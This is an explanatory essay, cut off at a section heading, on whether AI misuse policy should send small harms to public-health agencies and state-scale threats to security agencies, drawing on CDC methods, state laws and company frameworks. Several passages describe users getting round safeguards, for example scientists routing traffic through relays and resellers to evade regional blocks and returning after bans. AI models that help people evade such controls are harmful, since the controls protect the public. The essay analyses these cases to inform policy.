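# Should AI misuse policy treat small-scale harms as a public-health matter and state-scale threats as a national-security matter?

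## The proposal and the two kinds of regime

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. It includes a person asking a chatbot for help with a home-made bomb and government scientists using a model to make a pathogen more dangerous. Laws, company rules and police practice all affect misuse, and much of the argument about them is over how strict they should be. One proposal is to answer that question separately for two kinds of harm. Agencies that work in the manner of public health would handle small, frequent harms, and security agencies would handle threats on the scale of a state's weapons programme. Each would have its own tools and its own standard for an acceptable failure rate.

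The bomb case is real. In 2025 federal prosecutors indicted Michael Gann, of Long Island, New York. They alleged, according to NBC News' *Helped by AI, man built bombs he planned to detonate in Manhattan* (2025), that he had built seven bombs with the help of AI and had called the process "easier than buying gun powder". The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that he stored explosives on a rooftop in SoHo and threw one onto subway tracks. Nobody was hurt. Gann later pleaded guilty, according to CBS News' *Man convicted of making explosives, throwing one onto NYC subway tracks*, which puts the number of devices at six. His remark compares using AI with buying gunpowder, but the quantity that matters for policy is marginal uplift, which here means how much more he could do with a model than with a search engine and a library.

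The pathogen case is hypothetical, though states have built biological weapons without AI, and the Biological Weapons Convention has banned them for about half a century. Almost nothing that worked against Gann would work here. A military laboratory could run its own copy of a model, so refusing its requests or closing its account would not stop it. The police would not intervene, and a single release might be enough to cause mass casualties.

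The case for a split begins with that contrast. Rules strict enough to stop a pandemic weapon would block many chemistry students and crime novelists if applied to every chatbot conversation, while rules relaxed enough for those people would be reckless for pathogens. Both kinds of request go to the same models, so somebody has to decide which regime a risk belongs to, often before anyone knows what the user intends. The dividing line is the test for making that decision, and some laws and company policies already contain severity thresholds that might serve. Each regime also needs a tolerance, meaning the level of remaining harm it accepts in exchange for other benefits. The scheme has no single founding text, and the people who come closest to proposing it argue for only parts of it.

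The public-health regime covers diffuse harm, which consists of many separate small events caused by individuals or small groups, such as frauds, home-made weapons, or a shooting that one person plans. The total can be very large even though no single event is. The national-security regime covers state-scale threats, in which a single event could match what a government's weapons or cyber programme can do, whoever carries it out. A lone biologist with a pandemic virus would therefore belong to the national-security regime, and a lone bomb-maker to the public-health regime. The definition includes any actor because the barrier between states and everyone else may be getting lower. An essay from Brookings, the Washington think tank, warns that small groups without expertise, or even individuals, may now have access to capabilities that only advanced militaries and large states used to have.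 The blog essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) also classifies misuse by size, defining catastrophic misuse as people using AI to cause a catastrophe on a national or global scale.

The definitions do not cover a government that uses AI to harm its own citizens a little at a time, for instance by watching dissidents, because such a government is neither a small group nor the source of one vast event.

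### The public-health regime

A public-health regime is a set of rules and institutions for counting harms across a population and trying to lower their rate by the cheapest effective means, with the understanding that the rate will not reach zero. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets out the method in four steps in *About The Public Health Approach to Violence Prevention*.

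Officials first establish how often the harm happens, where, to whom and at whose hands, using police reports, medical examiners' files, hospital charts and surveys. Continuous counting is called incident surveillance, in the epidemiologist's sense of watching a population's numbers and not its individual members. For AI misuse this step has barely begun. In *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. One recent arrest was of a teenager in Montreal whom police suspected of planning a school attack. To turn the eleven into a rate, researchers would need to know how many plots there were altogether and how many people with violent plans used a chatbot and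 got nowhere, but they mostly learn of the cases that police choose to describe.

The next step is to identify risk factors, which make someone more likely to commit or suffer violence, and protective factors, which make it less likely. The CDC adds that a risk factor is not a cause. For AI misuse, one possible risk factor is which model a person uses. The ICCT researchers cite a test in which Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related prompts to 27 models and judged that a third of them gave helpful answers. Model choice would be a risk factor if that difference carried over to real plots, but showing this would take data on what users went on to do, which a test of prompts cannot provide.

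The remaining steps are to develop and test ways of preventing the harm, and then to spread the ones that work through training and technical help, while checking that they still suit each place. A measure is widely adopted only after it has lowered the harm in a trial, and a safeguard (any step a developer takes to stop a model from helping with harm) would have to pass the same test.

Violence was once a matter for the police, and health agencies took it up only fairly recently. In *History of Violence as a Public Health Problem*, Dahlberg and Mercy (2009) attribute the change to several developments. Vaccines, sanitation and new treatments had cut deaths from infectious disease, so homicide and suicide rose in the ranking of causes of death, and from 1965 both were consistently among the top fifteen in the United States. The homicide rate among males aged 15 to 19 rose 154 percent between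 1985 and 1991. Doctors had also come to accept that behaviour such as smoking contributes to heart disease and cancer, which made it easier to think of violence as something a health agency could work on. Child abuse and violence between partners, which were recognised as social problems in the 1960s and 1970s, had shown the limits of relying on the courts alone.

In 1979 the Surgeon General's report *Healthy People* made the control of violent behaviour one of fifteen national health priorities, and the targets that officials drew from it included fewer homicides among young black men and fewer privately owned handguns. The CDC set up a Violence Epidemiology Branch in 1983. Its investigators studied a series of child murders in Atlanta and a cluster of suicides in Plano, Texas, much as they would have studied a disease outbreak. In the 1990s the work moved from describing violence to testing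 remedies, which Mercy, Rosenberg and colleagues (1993) describe in *Public Health Policy for Preventing Violence* as a shift from reacting to violent acts to preventing them. With money from Congress, the CDC ran some of the first randomised trials of programmes to prevent youth violence, and Dahlberg and Mercy report that teaching social and emotional skills could significantly reduce aggressive behaviour. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, declared violence a leading public health problem worldwide.

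This is an insiders' history, since both authors worked on violence at the CDC. It is better evidence that the method can be applied to deliberate harm than that the method lowered national homicide rates. It also shows that the method needs many events to study. Trials of a school programme can compare hundreds of fights, but nobody can run a trial on a pandemic weapon.

### The national-security regime

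When there are no events to count, governments usually turn to a national-security regime, a set of rules and institutions meant to stop specific adversaries from gaining a capability. It uses secrecy, access limits and emergency powers, and aims to prevent any event at all. It has no official diagram like the CDC's, but the work involves four recurring tasks.

Officials name the adversary, such as a hostile state, a terrorist group or a smuggling network. They try to deny it the capability by controlling materials, knowledge or equipment, and by treaty where other governments will sign one. They keep secret both the dangerous knowledge and how much they know of the adversary's plans. When they judge a threat immediate, they act outside ordinary procedure. An essay in TIME applies this approach to AI. It calls for partnerships in which staff with security clearances would combine a government's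 classified intelligence with AI companies' proprietary data, including data on suspicious users, to spot threats that neither could see alone. These partnerships could publish very little, whereas a public-health agency would want to publish most of its findings.

AI complicates the first of those tasks. If the Brookings warning is right that a handful of amateurs could acquire capabilities that once belonged to states, the list of possible adversaries becomes very long, and a system for following a few known enemies starts to look like one for following everybody.

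The best-known academic account of what makes something a security matter is the theory of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. Buzan and Wæver belonged to the Copenhagen School. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the theory holds that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody with authority declares it a threat to the survival of something valued, such as the state, and the relevant audience accepts the claim. That acceptance permits emergency measures outside the normal rules. Until then the issue belongs to ordinary politics, where people argue about budgets and regulations. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet most societies take the accidents as given. Since September 2001, governments have used terrorism to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil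 rights.

Applied to AI misuse, the theory implies that whoever can move a risk from public health to national security gains powers that a health agency would never have, and so has a reason to keep moving risks across. But the theory describes how a label takes hold and does not measure the underlying danger. A pandemic pathogen would kill people under any label. Some critics also argue that the school is too quick to prefer ordinary politics, and that a problem as grave as climate change should be treated as a security matter so that governments put real resources into it. The same could be said of engineered pandemics.

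Another drawback is the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence, its neighbours cannot tell that its purpose is defensive, and they arm in turn, leaving everyone less safe. This could easily happen with pathogen research, since a laboratory developing vaccines may look from outside like one developing weapons.

### Criminal law

Michael Gann was caught under criminal law rather than under either regime, and any account of the proposal that leaves out criminal law will miss most of current practice.

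*Violence and Intentional Injuries* (Moore, Prothrow-Stith and colleagues, 1994) compares how the criminal justice and public health communities respond to violence. In a criminal case, attention moves quickly from the victim to the offender's intent, the danger of the conduct and the offender's record. Prosecutors may treat a threat with a gun more seriously than actual injuries inflicted with fists, because they regard the severity of an injury as partly luck. Health workers start with the injury and how to heal it, then work back to what made it likely. Moore and colleagues concede that these are caricatures, and that opinion varies as much within each community as between them.

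Gann's case shows the difference. He injured no one, but his conduct was gravely dangerous, and the law responded to that danger. A public-health regime for AI misuse would need to count near misses as well as injuries to learn from cases like his.

Moore and colleagues wanted the two approaches to work together, and expected criminal justice to remain the main response to violence because it has "the troops". Both regimes in the AI proposal would also depend on criminal justice. The CDC draws part of its data from police reports, and a security service that finds a terrorist cell at home will usually want arrests and a trial. Criminal law has much less power over a foreign government. It is also mainly reactive, although prosecutors sometimes act before a crime occurs. On 3 December 2026, a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards, according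 to Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

### Who has argued for something like this

AI researcher Richard Ngo's short talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024) gives the sharpest version of the idea that small actors and states need different policies. The usual argument for keeping a model closed is that terrorists could use an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, run and alter, to build a bioweapon. With state actors in view, Ngo says, "a lot of your conclusions might totally flip". Military programmes have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, and a state that wants AI for this purpose will have it whether or not anyone publishes a model. Openness then mainly helps defenders.

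The argument assumes that the state in question can get a capable model without help, which is plausible for the leading AI powers but less so for a poorer government that would depend on downloading someone else's. It also assumes that defenders gain a good deal from open models, which depends on whether knowing more about a pathogen leads to a vaccine faster than to a weapon. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument reverses the conclusion about only one tool, restrictions on open models. Ngo also sorts threats by who is acting, while the proposal sorts them by how bad one event could be. A terrorist and an army with the same pandemic virus would fall under the same national-security regime, but Ngo's reasoning calls for opposite policies on open models in the two cases. Sorting threats by scale would therefore leave that conflict inside one institution.

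Ngo does not propose two regimes, and the talk leans against such divisions. It mainly criticizes the habit of separating misuse from misalignment (AI systems pursuing harmful aims of their own). Ngo thinks the technical work overlaps heavily, since monitoring users and monitoring models need much the same machinery. The talk suggests thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, ranging from terrorist groups to much larger actors. People who fear small coalitions worry that AI will spread too widely, while people who fear large ones worry that too few people will control it. Ngo wanted a single frame so that AI safety would not split into these two camps.

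Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, does want a separation. Shlegeris distinguishes two meanings of "misuse". In the first, weak actors gain capabilities that favour attack over defence. The standard example is terrorists using AI to design a bioweapon that they could not make alone. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried hard to make one without AI and failed. In the second, people who are already powerful gain far more power over everyone else. For example, a head of government might stage a coup from within, or the chief executive of an AI company might become a dictator. Developers can work on the terrorist problem by training models to refuse, or by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, but those measures do little against people who control the model. Against them, Shlegeris suggests transparency, which makes a small conspiracy harder to hide, and security against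 insiders. Shlegeris complains that people defend work on misuse by pointing to terrorists, then talk as though it had dealt with the powerful as well.

One reply is that refusals would hinder a would-be dictator too. A chief executive would need a version of the model without refusals, and a company can guard that version. This is a fair point about a plot inside a company, but it applies less to officials who use AI for ordinary-looking surveillance, which safeguards may not flag.

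Shlegeris's distinction is between two rare, large-scale threats, terrorists with bioweapons and leaders staging coups. Shlegeris doesn't discuss diffuse harms such as fraud or home-made guns, or how much of either a society should tolerate. The distinction does suggest an objection to the security half of the proposal. A regime built on secrecy and restricted access gives a government more control, and in the power-concentration case the government may be the danger. The 2030 essay raises a similar concern, opposing measures that would keep advanced AI for "the blessed few" and calling for narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks.

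The public-health half of the proposal has its own precedent. In *AI Governance* (2024), an article in a public-health journal, Cason Schmit of Texas A&M University and co-authors argue that people who write rules for AI should borrow from public health. The main idea they borrow is harm reduction, the principle that a workable measure that lowers harm can be better than an ideal one that runs into practical obstacles. Here the ideal is binding law, which changes more slowly than the technology. They would begin with "soft law", meaning voluntary standards that an industry can revise quickly, and then give the standards force by tying them to regulation, as American regulators already do when they rely on a private body's accreditation of hospitals. They also want rule-makers to draw on public-health knowledge of the social causes of illness when weighing an AI system's risks, and to use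 public-health ethics to handle conflicts between individual privacy and the common good.

The article is about biased algorithms and widening inequality, not misuse or weapons. It uses harm reduction to choose which kind of law to start with, but not to decide how many injuries to accept. It cites a review of 638 soft-law frameworks for AI that found 78 themes, five related to health and none to public health. In 2024, its authors knew of no case where anyone had deliberately applied a public-health perspective to making rules for AI.

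## Where the dividing line could run

Whoever decides whether a risk belongs under public health or national security may have little more than a conversation to go on. Four facts could settle the choice: who is acting, how many people one event could kill, what kind of weapon the person wants, and how much the model adds to what the person could do without it. Laws and company policies already use all four, usually in combination.

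### Who is acting

The simplest test would assign governments and their agents to the national-security regime and everyone else to the public-health regime. It matches how most countries divide work between intelligence services and police, and it is close to how Ngo sorts threats. Even when applied correctly, it puts some cases in the wrong regime, because a lone biologist with a pandemic virus would fall under public health alongside fraudsters.

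A defender of the test could make an exception for the biologist. The larger problem is that hardly anyone can apply the test when it matters, because it depends on knowing the user's identity, employer and country. A developer has only an email address, a payment method, an internet address and whatever the user types, all of which a determined user can fake. An intelligence service may know which laboratories do military work, but it cannot see who is using the model.

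The best evidence on this comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on operations it had shut down since December 2025. Five of the cases concern biological research by users who got around Anthropic's regional blocks. One began in May 2026, when a classifier (a smaller automated system that blocks requests or answers that look dangerous) stopped a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application suggested that civilians were doing the research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with civilian and some with military ties, and routed their traffic through the United States. Anthropic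 banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

One account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A customer of that reseller had a Claude model draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Even with the investigation complete, it is hard to say whether that applicant was a state actor. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists in these cases meant harm. It recalls the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where most researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work and so would have given an honest but wrong answer about its purpose.

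Weapons cases are just as hard to classify. Anthropic found a Russia-based group using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could pick human targets without a person's approval. The company judged the group to be a small freelance team, not a state entity, and the group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. But the group also said it had funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence, a claim Anthropic could not verify.

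In cyber operations, an attacker's skill used to be a clue to who was responsible, but Anthropic's investigators no longer trust it. A political activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims that, a year earlier, would have required a team of specialists.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and they include only people it caught, so they cannot show how often such disguises succeed. They do show that identifying someone takes an investigation. The actor test is therefore useful afterwards, when a government is choosing between an arrest and a diplomatic protest, but nearly useless for routing a request as it arrives. Better information may not fix this. Qi Haotian, a contributor to the Brookings essays on AI and non-state actors, argues that companies, research communities and individual developers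 often sit between the state and everyone else, so a clean division would misdescribe them.

### How many people one event could kill

Two American states have set numerical thresholds for catastrophic AI harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing power. The statute's text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident, which excludes harms that build up over thousands of separate events.

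An earlier draft of the bill set the figure at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also began with 100 in its definition of "critical harm," as the National Law Review describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The amended act uses California's numbers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two states now share one definition of catastrophic risk. Nothing in epidemiology or the study of terrorism makes fifty a natural boundary, and legislators in both states evidently felt free to halve the figure.

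Both statutes require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on how they apply it, and New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee its law. Neither statute sets up a national-security regime for these risks.

The companies set the bar much higher. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but fall short of OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, goes further for its higher weapons threshold, which it ties to an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and Anthropic addresses statutory definitions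 such as California's in separate documents.

This test requires a forecast, and the people best placed to make it are government weapons scientists whose work is mostly secret. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in their TIME essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI companies lack the classified intelligence to judge such threats properly, and they propose security-cleared partnerships between governments and the companies.

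Forecasting the possible death toll takes almost no secret information in extreme cases. One person with a printed gun will not kill thousands, but a pathogen that spreads between people might. Cases in between are harder to judge. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway. *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, puts the deaths at 19, though other counts are lower. A more competent attack with the same substance could have killed far more. An agency that classified weapons by their usual toll might send nerve agents to the public-health regime. Classifying by the worst plausible toll would send them to security, along with many large conventional bombs. California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" points towards the worst plausible toll, but it leaves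 developers to decide what is foreseeable.

### What kind of weapon

A list of weapons can divide requests between the two regimes without forecasting. Requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons go to the security regime, and requests about guns or home-made explosives go to public health. The developer needs only the content of the conversation, which it has at once and a classifier can read. No other test can work that quickly, which is probably why lists appear in almost every existing policy.

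OpenAI's "tracked categories" are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as forms of misuse. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The code lists CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks that signatories must always assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to align its practice with the code and with California's act, covers the same four risks. Unlike California's act, the code sets no threshold based on deaths. Each company defines its own tiers of risk, mainly by what its models can do, and decides which tiers it will accept.

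A list of weapon types is only a proxy for severity, and sometimes a poor one. Brobst points out that explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical attacks by terrorists, and that no terrorist has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear attack. The 1995 Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, roughly nine times his figure for the Tokyo attack, yet under a CBRN list only the nerve agent would count as a security matter.

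Biology poses a different difficulty because the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. In two of Anthropic's five cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins, largely for stated therapeutic purposes, and the company's classifier mostly let the work through. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, but these were novel compounds that could become either drugs or poisons. The company concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. In effect, it conceded that checking the subject of a conversation is not enough and that somebody also has to check who is asking.

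Categories of harm can also overlap. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort AI harms into six kinds, including security threats, and acknowledge that a single practice can belong to several. This overlap does no damage in a primer for legislators, but it would matter a good deal to two agencies arguing over which of them should have acted on a warning.

### How much the model adds

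The remaining test is marginal uplift. A risk would fall under the security regime if a model made people much more capable of causing the harm, and under public health if a search engine would have helped nearly as much. The companies have built their CBRN thresholds around this idea, and the thresholds also take into account who receives the help.

OpenAI sets two capability levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" when it gives meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or when it could complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold when people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, could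 use it to make and deploy a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the upper threshold when it could replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Such a team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programmes.

A model reaches Google's main threshold when its help to people with low to medium resources would add expected harm at a "severe" scale. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for help that could lead to attacks with "significant but not severe" harm. With these two levels, Google comes closest of the three companies to drawing a line by severity within one kind of weapon.

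None of the CBRN thresholds in these documents now separates help for novices from help for states. Anthropic added one for help to "moderately resourced state programs" in March 2025, but the current version describes the team by its budget and training, so a rich cult could qualify as easily as a government. This seems an improvement, because it is hard to establish who a user works for.

The three companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For its upper threshold, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example. A fixed starting point prevents each new model from seeming harmless because it is only slightly better than the last. But it can also show large uplift from a model that gives people nothing they could not get from a rival's. Google deals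 with this later, when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, by considering whether other public models are as capable and less well protected. That is sensible for any one company, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

By 2026 the lower thresholds no longer distinguished one new model from another, at least at OpenAI. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, treats all three models in the family as High in both biology and cybersecurity, including the smallest and cheapest. Google had not reached its critical level that month, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), which quotes a Google vice president. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly unable to give a sophisticated biologist meaningful help, but that it can no longer be sure of this for its current models and has added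 stronger safeguards as a precaution. When all of a company's models are above the threshold, it has to sort individual requests, which again means using classifiers and lists of subjects.

Two experiments from early 2026 had rather different results on whether novices gain much from language models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

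*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial run between June and August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone for tasks resembling the steps of building a virus. About 5 percent of the model group completed the core sequence of tasks, against nearly 7 percent of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the model group succeeded against 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

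So few people finished in either group that the laboratory trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the outcome that matters most. It also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Still, the two results are consistent. A model can supply the knowledge that a novice lacks, but in 2025 it could not supply much of the manual skill. Hersman and Nelson report that in 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took test tubes to a White House office building to show officials the ingredients of a pandemic weapon that a chatbot had helped to identify. Casagrande already had a scientist's training, so his demonstration is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

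Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not reliably separate small-scale harms from state-scale threats. A model that writes and translates fluently greatly helps a fraudster, whose crimes are small, but may give almost no help to an established weapons laboratory. Uplift does determine whether the developer is the right party to act. If a model adds nothing to a particular danger, restricting the model will not reduce that danger under either a public-health or a national-security policy.

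### Six cases

The table applies the four tests to six cases. "Health" and "security" stand for the two regimes. Under the uplift test, a case goes to security when a model would add a lot to someone's ability to cause the harm.

| Case | Who acts | Deaths in one event | Kind of weapon | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed gun | Health | Health | Health | Health: plans already circulate |
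| Pipe bomb | Health | Health, almost always | Health | Unclear: manuals exist, but a model saves effort |
| Nerve agent | Health for a cult, security for an army | Borderline | Security | Security for novices, health for a state with its own chemists |
| Transmissible pathogen | Health for a lone biologist, security for a state laboratory | Security | Security | Disputed for novices, rising for trained teams |
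| Ransomware on a hospital | Health for a gang, security for a state service, often unknown | Health, unless damage is enormous | Depends on whether the list includes cyberattacks | Security: a model can do much of the work |
| Mass fraud | Health | Health: many small events | Health | Security: a model can write to thousands of victims |

The printed gun is the only case on which all four tests agree. The death toll and the kind of weapon give the same answer for four of the six cases but differ on nerve agents and ransomware, so an actual scheme would need a deliberate ruling on those two.

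Nerve agents seem fairly easy to place on the national-security side. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with them, so strict rules would produce few false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks), while wrongly allowing a harmful request could do severe damage. Ransomware is harder to place, because people use the same skills to protect hospitals as to attack them. Attacks on single organisations suit the public-health regime because they are frequent enough to count and compare, but an attack that disabled hospitals across a country at the same time would be a state-scale threat even if teenagers had launched it.

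These tests could reasonably serve different purposes. The possible size of a single event is the best reason for putting a danger under one regime or the other, and a list of weapons puts that reason in a form a classifier can apply. Uplift determines how much of the burden falls on developers, and the actor's identity matters mainly once an investigation is under way. OpenAI's framework already mixes tests. It tracks a capability only if there is a plausible and measurable path to severe harm that is new compared with existing tools and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Qi goes further, arguing that the gravest risks come from combinations of conditions, such as capable design tools in a country with weak laboratory oversight. That is probably true, but developers would find it very hard to apply a rule with so many conditions to a live conversation.

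### Whether AI dissolves the line

The Brookings essays warn that state-level capabilities may be reaching individuals. The most serious objection to dividing policy by scale of harm follows from this warning. If anyone can do what a military programme does, there may be no separate class of state-scale threats left to hand to a security agency.

The evidence for this is strongest in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached its Critical level. Its framework associates that level with catastrophe "from unilateral actors", including the hacking of military or industrial systems. OpenAI tightened its security, paused internal work that did not meet the new controls, and released the model to the public less than four weeks after the announcement.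 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra meets the Critical threshold, and that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company's safeguards keep ordinary customers from using that ability, but users could remove such safeguards from an open-weight model of the same strength.

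Anthropic's cyber cases show what people do with somewhat weaker models. One French-speaking criminal ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys programmers had left inside. Others, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group, broke into a software supplier and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A few years ago, an intelligence service might have needed a department to do this. Although the methods had reached state level, the harm was stolen records and ransom demands spread over many victims, the sort a public-health regime could count.

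The line is holding better in biology, for reasons that have little to do with AI policy. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of known viruses but cannot invent new viruses from nothing. He adds that nobody can manufacture a virus without access to key parts of the biology supply chain. But the barrier is falling. In a comparable engineering problem, designing proteins that stick to a chosen target, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half did by 2025, which made a task that would once have defeated a small team feasible for one.

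Kaelber also argues that chatbots are not the key tools in this work, and that stronger safeguards on frontier models would probably do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. If so, company thresholds based on how much a chatbot helps novices leave out some of the most important software.

Weapons engineering is a third case. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to work on guided rockets and on a ballistic missile with a stated range goal above 2,000 kilometres. The members already had hardware and expertise. They test-fired one rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. AI saved them the cost of hiring programmers but did not give them the capability of a state missile programme.

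So the objection defeats the actor test but is weaker against the others. A definition of state-scale threats based on the size of the event already includes individuals, and it stays coherent however many of them acquire the capability. Security agencies would have more work, though, because following a short list of adversaries would no longer be enough. That seems a real possibility for cyberattacks. For pathogens, governments can still act where people buy materials and equipment, since there are few such places even when the knowledge is widespread.

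### The complaint about conventional attacks

Critics also worry that the existing lines draw attention to the wrong dangers. In a Breaking Defense essay, Brobst accepts that CBRN threats deserve effort but notes that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and ordinary explosives. The Islamic State has circulated a guide to AI tools among its supporters and offers in-person training. Police described the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known person to use ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

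The Boston Marathon bombing killed five people, by Brobst's count, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino shooting killed 14, while the 2015 Paris attacks killed 130. Brobst attributes these gaps largely to differences in knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. If AI made attacks like Boston as deadly as Oklahoma City, the cumulative toll would be very large, even though no single attack would come near OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

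Two pairs of attacks are not quite enough evidence for that conclusion. The attackers also differed in numbers, targets and aims, and the Oklahoma City bombers learned what they needed from military training, printed manuals and a novel, long before chatbots existed. Brobst answers that easier access makes people more likely to use information, even if it was already public. This is plausible, and incident surveillance could test it.

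From the security side, Hersman and Nelson similarly complain that companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and organised groups. They also argue that tests for pandemic risk cannot replace tests on chemical weapons or explosives, because the technical steps are different, and they suspect that small attacks may be rehearsals for large ones. OpenAI's framework supports their complaint about chemical weapons. In a footnote, the company says it will prioritise biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and will use the results as indicators for the combined biological and chemical category.

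The companies have a fair reply. OpenAI says that its safeguards also cover many harms below its severe-harm bar, and that it set the bar high so the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic and Google likewise leave lesser harms to other policies. Some of the work critics wanted has begun. In its September report, Anthropic announced new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and tests of how well models can engineer conventional weapons.

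Brobst's remedies would have drawbacks too. They include giving conventional threats similar importance to CBRN threats, working with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts even when no conversation breaks the rules, and setting tighter limits on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. These last limits would restrict museum curators, mechanics and Ukrainian soldiers as well as militants. A developer can reply that its ordinary policies cover pipe bombs, but without published thresholds and test results for them, outsiders have much less to check than they do for pathogens.

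The two state laws also leave a gap. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53's fifty-person threshold applies only when a model gives expert-level assistance with a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If a person used a chatbot to plan another Oklahoma City bombing, the attack would kill more than three times the required number. But because the bomb would be conventional and a person would direct the attack throughout, the risk would not count as catastrophic in California, or in New York once the amended RAISE Act takes effect. Legislators could close the gap by adding large conventional explosives to the weapons covered, which would bring the weapon test closer to the measure it was meant to represent.

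## How much harm each regime accepts

Deciding which regime handles a risk doesn't determine how far that regime should go to reduce it. The two regimes would decide in different ways how much harm to accept.

### Average harm and the chance of a disaster

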